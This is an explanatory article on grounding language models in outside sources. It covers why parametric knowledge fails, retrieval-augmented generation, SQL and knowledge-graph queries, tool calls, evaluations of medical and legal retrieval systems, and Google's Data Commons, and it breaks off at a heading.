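# Grounding language models in knowledge bases, databases and sensor data

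## How a language model is connected to an outside source

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, one short piece at a time, what comes next. In training, an optimisation procedure adjusts billions of numbers, called the model's weights, until the predictions fit a very large collection of text. The weights end up storing much of what that text recorded about the world, so a model can name the capital of Peru without looking it up. Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its weights alone.

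Grounding makes a model's answer depend on information that a program fetches from an outside source when someone asks a question. The source may be a collection of documents, a company's database, a store of linked facts or a sensor. The program adds this information and the question to the context, which is the text the model reads when it answers, and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

### Where parametric knowledge runs out

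The need for an outside source is clearest for private facts. A firm's unpaid invoices were never in the training text, so the model's weights cannot contain them, and better training on public text will not add them.

Models get recent facts wrong for much the same reason. Every model has a training cutoff, a date after which nothing entered its training data. Developers usually publish a cutoff, but it is only approximate. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge can run a few months past the stated date, and recommends using the release date as the safe upper limit. Models are also unreliable when asked for their own cutoffs. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, *LLMLagBench* (2025) lists a cutoff of January 2025 according to the developer and April 2024 according to the model. Even when a fact predates the cutoff, the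 model may not give it. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tested small OLMo 2 models, with a cutoff around 2023, on 18 recurring facts whose right answer changes over the years. Some of the models' answers were years out of date.

Errors on rare facts are harder to explain, since many of those facts were in the training text. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, first distinguish systematic facts from arbitrary ones. The fact that 572 is smaller than 120,523 is systematic, because a model that has learned the rule can get it right without having seen that pair of numbers. A stranger's birthday is arbitrary because it follows from no rule, so a model that never saw it can only guess.

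A statistical method devised by Alan Turing can estimate how many such facts the model never saw. If the training text contains 1,000 statements of somebody's birthday, and 200 of them concern a person whose birthday appears nowhere else in it, the chance that the next such statement concerns somebody new is about 200 in 1,000, or 20%. A model that fits the text well will give statements about unseen people's birthdays roughly the same probability as they have in real writing. But it has to choose a date for each, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

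Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the argument to models that receive a question and may reply "I don't know". Their bound, which holds with 99% probability for arbitrary facts, is

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \delta - \frac{2}{W} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}}$$

Here err is the rate of false answers, and sr, the singleton rate, is the fraction of training examples whose question appears exactly once. $W$ is the number of possible wrong answers to a question (the smallest such number, if questions differ), and $N$ is the number of training examples. The term $\delta$ measures how badly calibrated the model is. (A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain.) With a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates per person and a billion examples, the two fractions each lower the bound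 by about half a percentage point, so the error rate is at least about 19%, minus $\delta$.

The theorem uses the number of facts a model saw once to estimate how many it never saw. It does not show that the model must forget a fact it saw once, and the model may well memorise it.

The theorem does not make false answers inevitable either. It applies to base models, which have completed only the first stage of training and are well calibrated because the training objective rewards calibration. A program that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, though it is useless. Later training could teach a model to abstain when it lacks the information, but Kalai and colleagues argue that models seldom do so because of how developers grade them. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and an abstention earn zero, even a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected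 score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. In their lead example, they asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Such answers are usually called hallucinations, which are confident statements that are false or that the given source does not support.

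This problem affects the strongest models less than the theory might suggest, at least for public facts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when shown the original passage up to the missing words, and as known only if the model could also answer four separate questions about it, two of them asked in reverse. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts, yet they failed to recall 26–34% directly, and 11–12% even when they could reason first. Rarity reduced recall far more than encoding. Gemini 3 Pro directly recalled 84.6% of the facts it had encoded from the most visited fifth of pages, but only 63.3% of those from the least visited fifth.

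Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, which tested 32 models on obscure facts on which published sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. The three strongest models failed outright on only 2–3% of 1,094 questions, but the best of them gave both documented answers 52.4% of the time. On AA-Omniscience, a harder test of factual recall in economically relevant fields, the best accuracy is 68%, by Claude Fable 5.1, according to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*.

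An outside source is useful even for facts the model has seen. Kalai and Vempala note that consulting a database of facts at answering time can be worthwhile even if the database contains only facts from the training data.

### One question, step by step

Suppose a town has two public libraries, one on Elm Street and one at the harbour, and a resident asks when the Harbour library closes on Saturday. A model with no outside source might answer 17:00, a sensible guess for libraries in general. To ground the answer, a system goes through five steps.

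1. Choose a source. The town's web pages, the library service's own database and a live feed from the branch could all hold the answer, and they need not agree.
2. Form a request. The resident's sentence becomes something the source can process: a search phrase, a database query or a call to a program.
3. Fetch. Ordinary software, not the model, runs the request and returns whatever matches.
4. Place the result in the context. The returned text goes next to the question, ideally with its origin and date, and often with an instruction to rely on it.
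5. Answer. The model generates a reply from everything in the context.

In the fifth step, the model still draws on the parametric knowledge in its weights, and nothing in the mechanism makes it prefer the fetched text. Many failures in grounded systems come from this. Others come from the first step, where a poor choice of source undermines every later step.

The sources differ mostly in the second step, in the form the request takes.

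### Searching text by similarity

Documents have no columns to query, so a system that draws on them has to find the right passage by its subject. It first cuts the documents into passages. A second, usually smaller model then turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts on similar subjects lie close together. The question gets an embedding too, and the system looks for the passages nearest to it. The common measure of nearness is the cosine of the angle between two lists $a$ and $b$:

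$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds the products. The bottom divides by their lengths, so only direction matters. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but this example uses two. If the library question is (3, 4), a passage on opening hours is (4, 3) and a passage on parking is (4, −3), all three have length 5. The cosine is (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96 for the opening hours and (12 − 12)/25 = 0 for the parking. The system ranks all passages by cosine and passes on the k best. The designer chooses k, often five or ten.

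An older method, whose standard form is BM25, ranks passages by the words they share with the request and gives rare words more weight. It will miss a passage headed "When we shut at weekends" if the request shares none of its words, though an embedding should catch it. But it works well for names and part numbers, which need an exact match. Many systems run both methods and merge the rankings.

The name retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, for searching a collection and generating an answer from what turns up comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each and joined a retriever, which scores passages, to a generator, which writes. For a question $x$ and a possible answer $y$, the simpler of their two versions computes

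$$p(y \mid x) \;\approx\; \sum_{z \,\in\, \text{top-}k} p_\eta(z \mid x)\; p_\theta(y \mid x, z)$$

The formula multiplies the retriever's weight for each of the k best passages $z$ by the probability that the generator would write the answer after reading the question and that passage alone, then adds up the results. The subscripts $\eta$ and $\theta$ stand for the parameters of the retriever and the generator. If two passages have weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and the generator would write "18:00" with probability 0.9 after the first and 0.2 after the second, the answer's total is 0.63 + 0.06 = 0.69. The other version computes this sum separately for each token of the answer, so one sentence can draw on several passages. To weight a passage, the retriever multiplies the question's and the passage's embeddings entry by entry, adds up the products, and takes the exponential of the sum. This sum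 is the cosine similarity without the division by the embeddings' lengths.

The RAG system gave exactly the reference answer 44.5% of the time on Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions. T5, which has no retrieval, scored 34.5%, even though it has 11 billion weights and the RAG system's generator has only 400 million. When Lewis and colleagues replaced the embedding search with BM25, the score on their development questions fell from 44.0% to 31.8%. On FEVER, where the task is to check a claim against Wikipedia, BM25 scored slightly higher than the embedding search, probably because such claims contain many names.

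"Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks" tested whether replacing the document collection a model searches would update its answers. The test covered 82 offices, such as the presidency of Peru, whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018. The same model answered questions about them using a Wikipedia copy from each date. It named 70% of the 2016 holders correctly with the 2016 copy and 68% of the 2018 holders with the 2018 copy. With the copies mismatched, accuracy dropped to 12% for the 2016 holders and 4% for the 2018 holders. Replacing the collection therefore updated the answers without retraining, but the result also shows that an outdated collection keeps the answers out of date.

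When none of the retrieved passages contained the answer to a question from Natural Questions, the system still answered correctly 11.8% of the time. It drew partly on clues in the passages and partly, no doubt, on parametric knowledge, which the generator had learned in training.

### Formal queries: tables and triples

The library service probably keeps its hours in a relational database, which stores facts as rows in tables. Three rows will do:

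| branch | day | closes |
|---|---|---|
| Elm Street | Saturday | 16:00 |
| Elm Street | Sunday | 13:00 |
| Harbour | Saturday | 18:00 |

If the table's name is `opening_hours`, the resident's question becomes this query in SQL, the standard language of relational databases:

```
SELECT closes FROM opening_hours
WHERE branch = 'Harbour' AND day = 'Saturday';
```

The database returns 18:00. Translating an ordinary question into such a query is called text-to-SQL, and the model needs the names of the tables and columns in its context to do it. A query gives exact results and can count, add and compare over every row, whereas a similarity search returns passages that resemble the question. "Which branch stays open latest on Saturday?" is therefore easy to answer with a query but hard to answer with a search, unless a passage already states the answer.

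A knowledge graph stores the same facts as triples of subject, relation and object:

- (Elm Street library, closes on Saturday at, 16:00)
- (Elm Street library, closes on Sunday at, 13:00)
- (Harbour library, closes on Saturday at, 18:00)

A triple holds only two things and the relation between them, so here the day is part of the relation. The alternative is to add a node for each opening period, with its own triples for the branch, the day and the time. The advantage of triples is that a program can follow links from one to the next. Given (Harbour library, is run by, Port District) and (Port District, has phone number, 555 0142), it can start at the library and find the number to ring. The usual query language for triples is SPARQL. A query is a triple with a blank in it, roughly (Harbour library, closes on Saturday at, ?), and the store returns whatever fills the blank.

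Formal queries usually need exact names. A query for `'Harbor'` returns nothing if the database spells the name differently, whereas a similarity search would still find it. *Position* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of what graphs can do for language models, describes one remedy for SPARQL in which the model writes the structure of the query and a lookup in the graph supplies the exact identifiers.

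### Tool calls, and models that search for themselves

The Harbour branch is closing early today because its boiler has failed, but neither the web pages nor the table will show this. The system needs a live source, which it reaches through a tool call. A tool call is a structured request that the model issues to a program, whose result is added to the model's context. The developer describes the available programs to the model beforehand. Instead of answering straight away, the model writes something like `branch_status(branch="Harbour")`. The surrounding software runs the call and returns `open: yes, closes today: 17:00, as of: Saturday 14:05`, which the model uses to write its reply. The time stamp is useful because the branch's status may change after the reading is taken.

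A tool call can also wrap the other two methods, since document searches and SQL queries are programs like any other, and most current systems offer them to the model this way. This is the main change since 2020. Lewis and colleagues' system retrieved passages for every input, even when they weren't needed, and used the input itself as the search query. A current model decides whether to search, writes its own query, reads the results, and searches again if they seem inadequate. Most systems have also dropped the weighted sum and instead put all the passages in one long context for the model to read.

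A language model that answers few questions correctly from memory can still do quite well with a search tool. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) scored 15 models on one set of questions answered from memory and another answered with search. Scores ranged from 15.8% to 76.4% from memory, but only from 60.0% to 83.8% with search. GPT-5 mini scored 16.0% from memory and 67.9% with search, Claude 4.5 Opus 30.6% and 73.2%, and Gemini 3 Pro 76.4% and 83.8%. Because the two sets contain different questions, the gap between a model's two scores does not measure how much search adds.

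Letting a model choose its sources also has a drawback, because its parametric knowledge then influences what it reads. *FrontierFinance* (2026) tracked which web pages models opened while working on financial questions. Of the pages Claude Fable 5 tried to read, 26.7% were on sites that no earlier search had turned up, which it visited from memory. Gemini 3.6 Flash did this for none of the 1,093 pages it tried to read. Going straight to the US securities regulator's site often reflects expertise, but addresses recalled from memory failed much more often than those found by searching, sometimes because the site blocked the visit and sometimes because the page did not exist.

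### Correct, faithful and supported

A grounded answer can be good or bad in several ways, and much confusion in this field comes from failing to distinguish them. An answer is correct if it matches the facts. It is faithful if it matches the source it relies on, even if that source is wrong. It is supported if the context contains evidence for it.

In the earlier library example, the doors close at 17:00 on the day of the broken boiler. If the system fetches only the table row and replies "18:00, according to the opening hours table", its answer is faithful to the source but wrong. The same happens with a stale fact, one that was true when recorded but has since been replaced.

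Suppose the search returns only the passage on parking, and the model replies "17:00", its general guess about libraries. That happens to be correct today, but nothing in the context supports it. A grader who looks only at the final answer will mark it right without learning whether the system can find out when a library shuts. At least some of the 11.8% that Lewis and colleagues measured must be of this kind. A careful system would have detected that it lacked sufficient context, meaning enough information for a definite answer, and abstained.

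In a third case, the system fetches both the table row and the live status, and replies "17:00, according to the opening hours table". The answer is correct and the live status supports it, but the citation is unfaithful because the table lists 18:00. A reader who checks the table may well distrust the correct answer.

When a model guesses a birthday it never saw in training, it has nothing to check the guess against. Once a source is in the context, a person can compare the answer with it, and a program can reject answers that do not match. Kalai and Vempala conclude that there is no clear statistical reason why a model must invent things about a document in its context, but models still do. In the part of the FACTS suite that tests whether long answers stick to a supplied document, the best score Cheng and colleagues recorded was 74.2%, by Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2% on that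 part, compared with 57.1% on other questions it answered from memory. Sticking to a text appears to be a separate skill from knowing facts, and even a perfect check against the source will miss errors in the source itself.

### When the source returns nothing

Ask the three-row table when the Harbour library closes on Sunday, and the query returns no rows. What should the model tell the resident?

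Under the closed-world reading, anything the database does not record is false. Harbour has no Sunday row, so it does not open on Sunday. Under the open-world reading, missing information is unknown, so Harbour may be shut on Sunday or nobody may have entered its hours yet. The choice also affects positive answers. If a query counts the branches open on Sunday and returns 1, the result means "exactly one" under the closed-world reading and "at least one" under the open-world reading.

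Whether a missing entry means "false" or "unknown" depends on whether whoever keeps the records undertakes to enter every case. An airline's timetable is complete in this sense, so a flight missing from it does not run. A hospital's allergy list is not, so a patient with no entry for penicillin may be free of the allergy or may never have been asked. A model that reports "no penicillin allergy" from that empty result makes a dangerous inference, even though the query was accurate. People usually read business databases as closed (missing means false) and knowledge graphs as open (missing means unknown). There are good reasons for this, since a payroll table should list all staff and no graph of general knowledge could list every fact, but the format does not determine which reading is correct.

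Document search is nearly always open, since an empty result shows only that this request found no matching passage in this collection. The model cannot tell from an empty result whether a source is open or closed, so somebody who knows the records has to state this in the context. A single line is often enough, such as "This table lists all opening hours; if a day is missing, the branch is closed."

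## Retrieved documents in medicine and law

Medicine and law seem well suited to retrieval because most of what doctors and lawyers need to know is already written down, the texts change often, and neither profession can act on an answer without knowing its source. Experts in both fields have checked the output of retrieval systems by hand and found many problems.

### Three stages, graded separately

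In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) report the most detailed medical test. They gave 200 questions to two models from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Each model answered every question with and without retrieval, for a total of 800 answers. Half of the questions came from patients using an online consultation service, and the rest imitated the US medical licensing exam and included long case histories. Eighteen medical experts made 80,502 judgements about the retrieved passages and the answers.

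To make their system typical, Kim and colleagues surveyed 29 earlier papers and copied the usual choices. Their search model, MedCPT, was trained on search logs from PubMed, a database of biomedical articles. For each question, it retrieved the 16 nearest passages from a collection of 23.9 million PubMed articles, 29.9 million Wikipedia passages, 18 textbooks, a set of teaching articles for clinicians and 723,000 passages of clinical guidelines.

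Most earlier studies had looked only at the final answer, which does not show whether the search or the model caused an error. Kim and colleagues therefore graded three stages: finding passages, selecting the ones to rely on, and writing the answer. They used a list of "must-have" statements for each question, the facts that a correct answer has to include. A passage on the right subject counted as relevant only if it supported at least one of these statements, fully or in part.

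The search did badly by that standard. On average, 22% of the 16 passages were relevant (28% for patients' questions and 15% for exam questions, where the detail in the case histories made the search harder). For 31% of the questions, none of the 16 was relevant. Together, the passages supported 33% of the must-have statements, so the models had only their parametric knowledge for the rest.

The models then had to pick out the useful passages, about 3.5 of the 16. GPT-4o cited 1.8 relevant and 2.6 irrelevant passages per question, and Llama cited 1.2 relevant and 1.6 irrelevant ones. References supplied from memory made up 38% of Llama's citations and 10% of GPT-4o's. The researchers could not trace 77% of Llama's references from memory, often because the title or the authors did not exist, compared with 13% of GPT-4o's.

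The answers came out slightly worse than without retrieval. This table gives the change in percentage points:

| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with no false statement | −6.0 | −1.0 |
| Statements that are true | −1.6 | −1.9 |
| Answers with every must-have statement | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Must-have statements covered | −0.4 | −5.4 |

The measure in the first row is much stricter than the one in the second, because an answer contained about 20 checkable statements and a single false one failed the whole answer. If each statement had an independent 98% chance of being true, only 67% of such answers would be free of error.

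GPT-4o's drop on that measure, from 68% to 62%, amounts to 12 answers out of 200, and experts who graded the same statements agreed only moderately on which were true (0.51 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). This is weak evidence that retrieval generally does harm, but much better evidence that a typical system did not help. Multiple-choice accuracy, which needs no human grader, did not improve either. On the full set that the exam questions came from, GPT-4o went from 71.1% to 70.5% with retrieval and Llama from 49.4% to 45.8%.

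Retrieval helped when all the stages worked. When the search found support for a must-have statement and the model cited it, GPT-4o's coverage of such statements rose from 68.2% to 71.7%, and Llama's from 50.5% to 56.9%. Some of this gain is automatic, since a model that cites a passage has usually taken something from it. When the search found no support, Llama's coverage fell from 51.3% to 44.8%. With 16 passages about other things in its context, Llama left out facts it had stated without retrieval.

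### How a related passage spoils an answer

One of the questions was "How long does this year's flu usually last?" Without retrieval, both models correctly explained how long a person with flu stays ill.

With retrieval, the trouble began in the search, which returned passages on past influenza trends and on whole populations. These passages probably scored well because they concern the same disease and mention many years and durations. An embedding captures what a text is about much better than what the person asking wants to know. A careful reader would have set these passages aside at the selection stage, but the models based their answers on them and, in the final stage, wrote about the length of the flu season. Such an answer can be true and faithful to its sources in every sentence without helping someone who is ill with a fever.

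Numbers in a retrieved passage can also mislead the model. Asked for the safest amount of Advil to take at one time, GPT-4o with retrieval answered 400 mg. Several of the retrieved studies had used 400 mg as their standard single dose, but they were comparing drug formulations or testing safety under other conditions. In another case, GPT-4o without retrieval judged a prolactin level of 28 ng/mL normal. With retrieval, it called the level abnormal, apparently because a passage gave an upper limit of 25, which did not apply to that case.

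When a medical collection includes all of Wikipedia, the search can return passages unrelated to the question. For "Is poison ivy contagious between people?", it returned text about the DC Comics villain Poison Ivy and a 1992 film, and Llama described the villain.

### Filtering passages and rewriting the query

Kim and colleagues tried two fixes that don't change the search model or the answering model. The first is a filter, a separate copy of Llama that reads the question with one passage at a time and answers "Yes" or "No" to whether the passage contains supporting evidence. Before training, only 48% of the passages it kept were relevant. After training on 3,200 of the experts' relevance labels, that figure rose to 59%, and the filter kept 66% of the relevant passages.

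The second repair rewrites the query. The model first works through the question step by step without any passages, and the system then uses this draft answer as the search phrase. The draft leaves out incidental detail when the question is a long case history, and adds medical terms that a good passage is likely to contain when the question is short. On MedQA, a standard set of exam questions, the share of relevant passages rose from 13% to 32%, although here the trained filter judged relevance, not a person. If the draft is wrong, however, the system searches for passages that resemble the wrong answer.

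The next table shows Llama's accuracy on five sets of multiple-choice questions, with 32 passages wherever retrieval was on:

| Question set | No retrieval | Plain retrieval | Both repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 67.2% | 63.6% | 74.0% |
| MMLU (medical part) | 73.8% | 73.8% | 80.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (medical part) | 62.0% | 64.2% | 63.1% |
| MedMCQA | 52.8% | 62.0% | 64.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 13.6% | 18.0% | 21.8% |

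The largest gain is 12 points on MedMCQA, but plain retrieval accounts for 9.2 of those points. The repairs matter most on MedQA, where they turn a loss of 3.6 points into a gain of 6.8 (9.0 with 16 passages). On MMLU-Pro, retrieval with the repairs scores slightly lower than plain retrieval.

GPT-4o gained 3.4 points on MedMCQA and 6.6 on MedXpertQA at its best settings. It gained nothing on the other three sets, where it already scored between 86% and 93% without retrieval. Retrieval seems to help where the model lacks the knowledge and mostly to distract it elsewhere. Kim and colleagues therefore suggest testing whether retrieval helps on a small sample before switching it on. They also tried the word-matching method BM25 and a newer embedding model, but neither came out ahead across the five sets, so changing the search method was no substitute for the repairs.

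### True statements, wrong impression

Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators* that a system could pass all of these checks on truth and still mislead patients. In their view, patients may take something quite different from an accurate AI summary than they would from the original page, let alone from a conversation with a clinician. Drawing on a large analysis of queries about disputed diagnoses and the safety of procedures, they describe how systems strip facts of their context, omit critical sources and reinforce patients' misconceptions.

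An invented case shows how these faults combine. A woman of 78 writes, "This operation is safe, isn't it?" The system finds a hospital page and replies that 1% of patients have serious complications, but the page gives that figure for patients under 60. Another study in the collection found a much higher rate among older patients, but the search ranked it low because the woman's wording favoured pages that call the operation safe. The reply badly misinforms her even though it matches its source.

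A program that compares each sentence with the cited passage would approve that reply. The list of must-have statements that Kim and colleagues used might catch the omission, if its writer had thought of the patient's age. Wong and colleagues recommend that systems take account of pragmatics, the study of how people infer more from a sentence than it literally states, and that they get better at understanding the source document as a whole. Their evidence bears more directly on the answers systems give than on what patients go on to believe or do.

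*CORA* is a system that plans its own searches over guidelines, textbooks and case reports. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested how physicians performed with such help. According to the title, their accuracy improved, but despite their professional training, they also relied on the model when they should not have.

### When guideline retrieval helps

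That accuracy gain is one of many findings in retrieval's favour. *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026) reviews earlier clinical evaluations, including one on whether patients were fit for surgery, and reports that retrieval consistently reduced hallucinations and improved factual correctness compared with models alone. *MDIA* (2026) reports that a system that searches guidelines from NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England, reached 99.5% faithfulness and cut unsafe responses by 67%. Advice that is faithful to a guideline can still be unsuitable for the patient. The review *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging and clinical decision support* describes an experiment in which models followed guidelines significantly more often in simulated cases when retrieval supplied the guidelines.

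Other results are mixed. *Application of artificial intelligence in hepatology* reports that liver specialists judged the answers of LiVersa, a retrieval system for liver disease, to be more accurate than those of some general models but less comprehensive and less safe. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease*, a review of dementia care, found only one retrieval system among its included studies, and that system made answers more usable but not more accurate.

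Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences between the collections searched. Guidelines made up little more than 1% of what Kim and colleagues searched, if each PubMed article is counted as one passage. A guideline system searches only guidelines, and its test questions often come from the same text. The 50 questions in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, for instance, derive from the German guideline on mouth cancer that the tested models could consult. The collection is then sure to contain the answer, and there are few wrong documents to retrieve. Such a test measures what retrieval can do once somebody has picked the right document, which nobody has done when a patient asks a question.

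A Brazilian comparison shows how much the choice of source matters. *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026) trained a model with 14 billion weights on Brazil's official clinical guidelines. The model answered from what it had learned in training and beat Google's AI Overview, which bases its answers on web search results, by 13.4 points on one test of Brazilian healthcare and 8.1 on another.

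The studies also differ in how much the model already knew. *MDIA* examined the cases on which its diagnostic system scored zero and traced 62.8% of them to specific missing knowledge, such as a 2017 update to advice on preventing heart infections. Retrieval could supply such knowledge, but the predicted gain from adding guidelines was only 3–5 percentage points overall.

Finally, the studies measure different things. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Wu, 2026) reviewed 157 health studies from 2024 to May 2026. Only 30% tested the search separately, and only 26% checked whether answers agreed with the retrieved text, so most published gains are in scores for the final answer alone. In 89% of the studies, all testing was offline, away from clinical work.

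### Paid legal research tools

The collection is only part of the problem, even for legal research tools that search their own databases of cases and statutes, such as Westlaw, which belongs to Thomson Reuters, and its rival LexisNexis. LexisNexis advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero".

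Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested these claims in spring 2024. They wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before running any, so that nobody could suspect them of picking only questions that produced wrong answers. Eighty were general research questions, some from bar exam practice, and 70 were about law that varies by place or had changed over time. Another 30 were about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The remaining 22 rested on a false premise, such as a request for a case showing that a pedestrian commits theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise reach somebody's solar panels.

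Whether a legal research tool hallucinates depends on how hallucination is defined. Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained anything false or cited a source that did not support the claim. They classed refusals and correct answers without citations as incomplete. LexisNexis's promise holds only in a narrower sense, in which a citation passes if it links to a real document. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool could cite *Brown v. Board of Education* for everything and never hallucinate by that test. When they asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it linked to a real case. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) goes further, arguing that even a real authority supports a claim only if it fits the jurisdiction, the date and the stage of the proceedings.

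They graded every answer by hand, and another grader, working independently, agreed on 85% of a sample. The first three columns of figures below are shares of all answers. The last three are shares of hallucinated answers, and they overlap because one answer can fail for more than one reason.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Poor search | Inapplicable source | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
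| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 47% | 38% | 28% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 20% | 23% | 61% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | over 1 in 6 | 34% | 34% | 49% |

GPT-4 without retrieval hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026), which takes the figure from the study's chart. Retrieval helped, but not nearly enough to justify the advertising. Ask Practical Law AI kept its error count down mainly by leaving most questions without a complete answer, and the complete answers it gave were wrong about as often as they were right.

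Most of Lexis+ AI's errors came from its search. For a question about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, it relied on a source defining "moral turpitude". As in the flu example, the retrieved passage sounded relevant but concerned something else. Westlaw's tool usually failed by misinterpreting suitable documents. One answer stated that the Supreme Court in *Robers v. United States* had treated the return of collateral as a return of part of a loan, when the court had decided the opposite. Another stated that Nebraska's highest court had reversed the US Supreme Court on federal law, which no state court can do.

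Westlaw's tool also had more chances to make mistakes because its answers were longer, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI.

More worryingly, Magesh and colleagues repeatedly found the system stating a rule from an overruled case without citing that case. They suspect that it writes its answer first and adds citations afterwards, leaving out any case that carries a warning flag. If so, the safeguard leaves the bad law in the answer but removes the citation when readers most need to check it.

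### The vendors' reply and newer tests

An earlier version of the study covered only one Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law AI. In *AI on Trial*, Thomson Reuters fairly objected that this tool searches a library of practical guides and was never meant for research into cases and statutes. But the researchers said the company had refused them access to the Westlaw tool several times, as LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) reports. Once they had access, they found that the Westlaw tool hallucinated at nearly twice the rate of Lexis+ AI. Thomson Reuters then cited about 90% accuracy in its own tests and suggested that the study had used kinds of question its customers rarely ask. LexisNexis promoted its lead over its competitor in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*.

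The point about unusual questions is partly valid. Magesh and colleagues made their question set hard on purpose, and they state that their rates do not estimate how often lawyers encounter errors in daily work. Their figures still refute the claim that retrieval had solved the problem. The figures are also old, and LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) urges caution about them because both companies have since released new products.

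An independent test from October 2025 gives a better picture of newer tools, though not of the market leaders. The evaluation company Vals AI put 210 research questions to three legal products, ChatGPT and lawyers. According to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025), the lawyers were accurate 71% of the time, the legal products 79–81% and ChatGPT 80%. On the quality of their cited sources, the legal products averaged 76% and ChatGPT 70%. Specialist databases thus seem to have improved citations but not accuracy. Accuracy dropped by 11 points on questions that spanned several states. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part, and a third large vendor, vLex, withdrew before publication.

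Searching a small, well-chosen collection does not guarantee a good answer. In *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026), experienced defenders gave relevant legal briefs to NotebookLM, Google's tool for answering questions about a set of documents, and put 100 queries to it. They found problems in 66% of the outputs, including failures to address finer points of law.

*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that the rate of hallucinated citations did not fall consistently over eight generations of ChatGPT models, and that GPT-5.1 did worse than the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024. It also cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. Most reported incidents involve consumer chatbots, as *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) noted when the total was a little over 400, so the count is weak evidence about paid research tools.

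Some court cases do involve the paid legal research tools. In April 2026 a US federal appeals court ruled in *U.S. v. Farris* on a brief that a lawyer's staff had prepared with Westlaw's newer product, CoCounsel. LLRX reports that the brief cited real cases but contained false quotations and misleading arguments. The court held that citing real cases did not excuse the lawyer, who should have checked what the brief said about them.

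## Public statistics: Google's DataGemma and Data Commons

Questions about unemployment, population or disease rates usually need a number, rather than the passages of text that doctors and lawyers mostly search for. A statistical agency has often published that number in a table. Numbers are easier to check than paraphrases, but the right one can be hard to find because agencies use different layouts, different names for the same place and different definitions of terms such as "unemployed".

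Data Commons, which Google launched in 2018, gathers statistics from the United Nations, national census bureaus, health ministries and other public bodies. It stores them as a knowledge graph with one schema, a shared vocabulary for variables and places. The paper *Data Commons* (Guha, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2023) explains how the schema splits a complicated variable into parts. For example, "Population of Hispanic women" becomes a count of things whose type is person, gender is female and race is Hispanic. Two agencies' figures can then share a description even if their column headings differ.

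*Knowing When to Ask* (Radhakrishnan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that Data Commons held more than 250 billion data points by September 2024. It had over 180,000 variables for the United States, far fewer for other rich countries and fewer still for the rest of the world. Outside the US, it had little data on individual states or districts.

*Knowing When to Ask* describes DataGemma, an experiment that connected Google's open Gemma models to Data Commons. The models are old now, but the experiment tried two opposite approaches and counted several kinds of failure separately, which few later tests have done.

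Both methods used an interface that turns ordinary questions into database requests. It splits a question into a variable (the unemployment rate), a place (Spain) and attributes such as a ranking or a rate of change. An embedding search finds the variable, a name lookup finds the place, and the software fits the parts into one of a few templates. The team preferred ordinary language to SQL because the questions are shorter and the model doesn't have to memorise identifiers for millions of variables.

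### Looking up each figure after writing it

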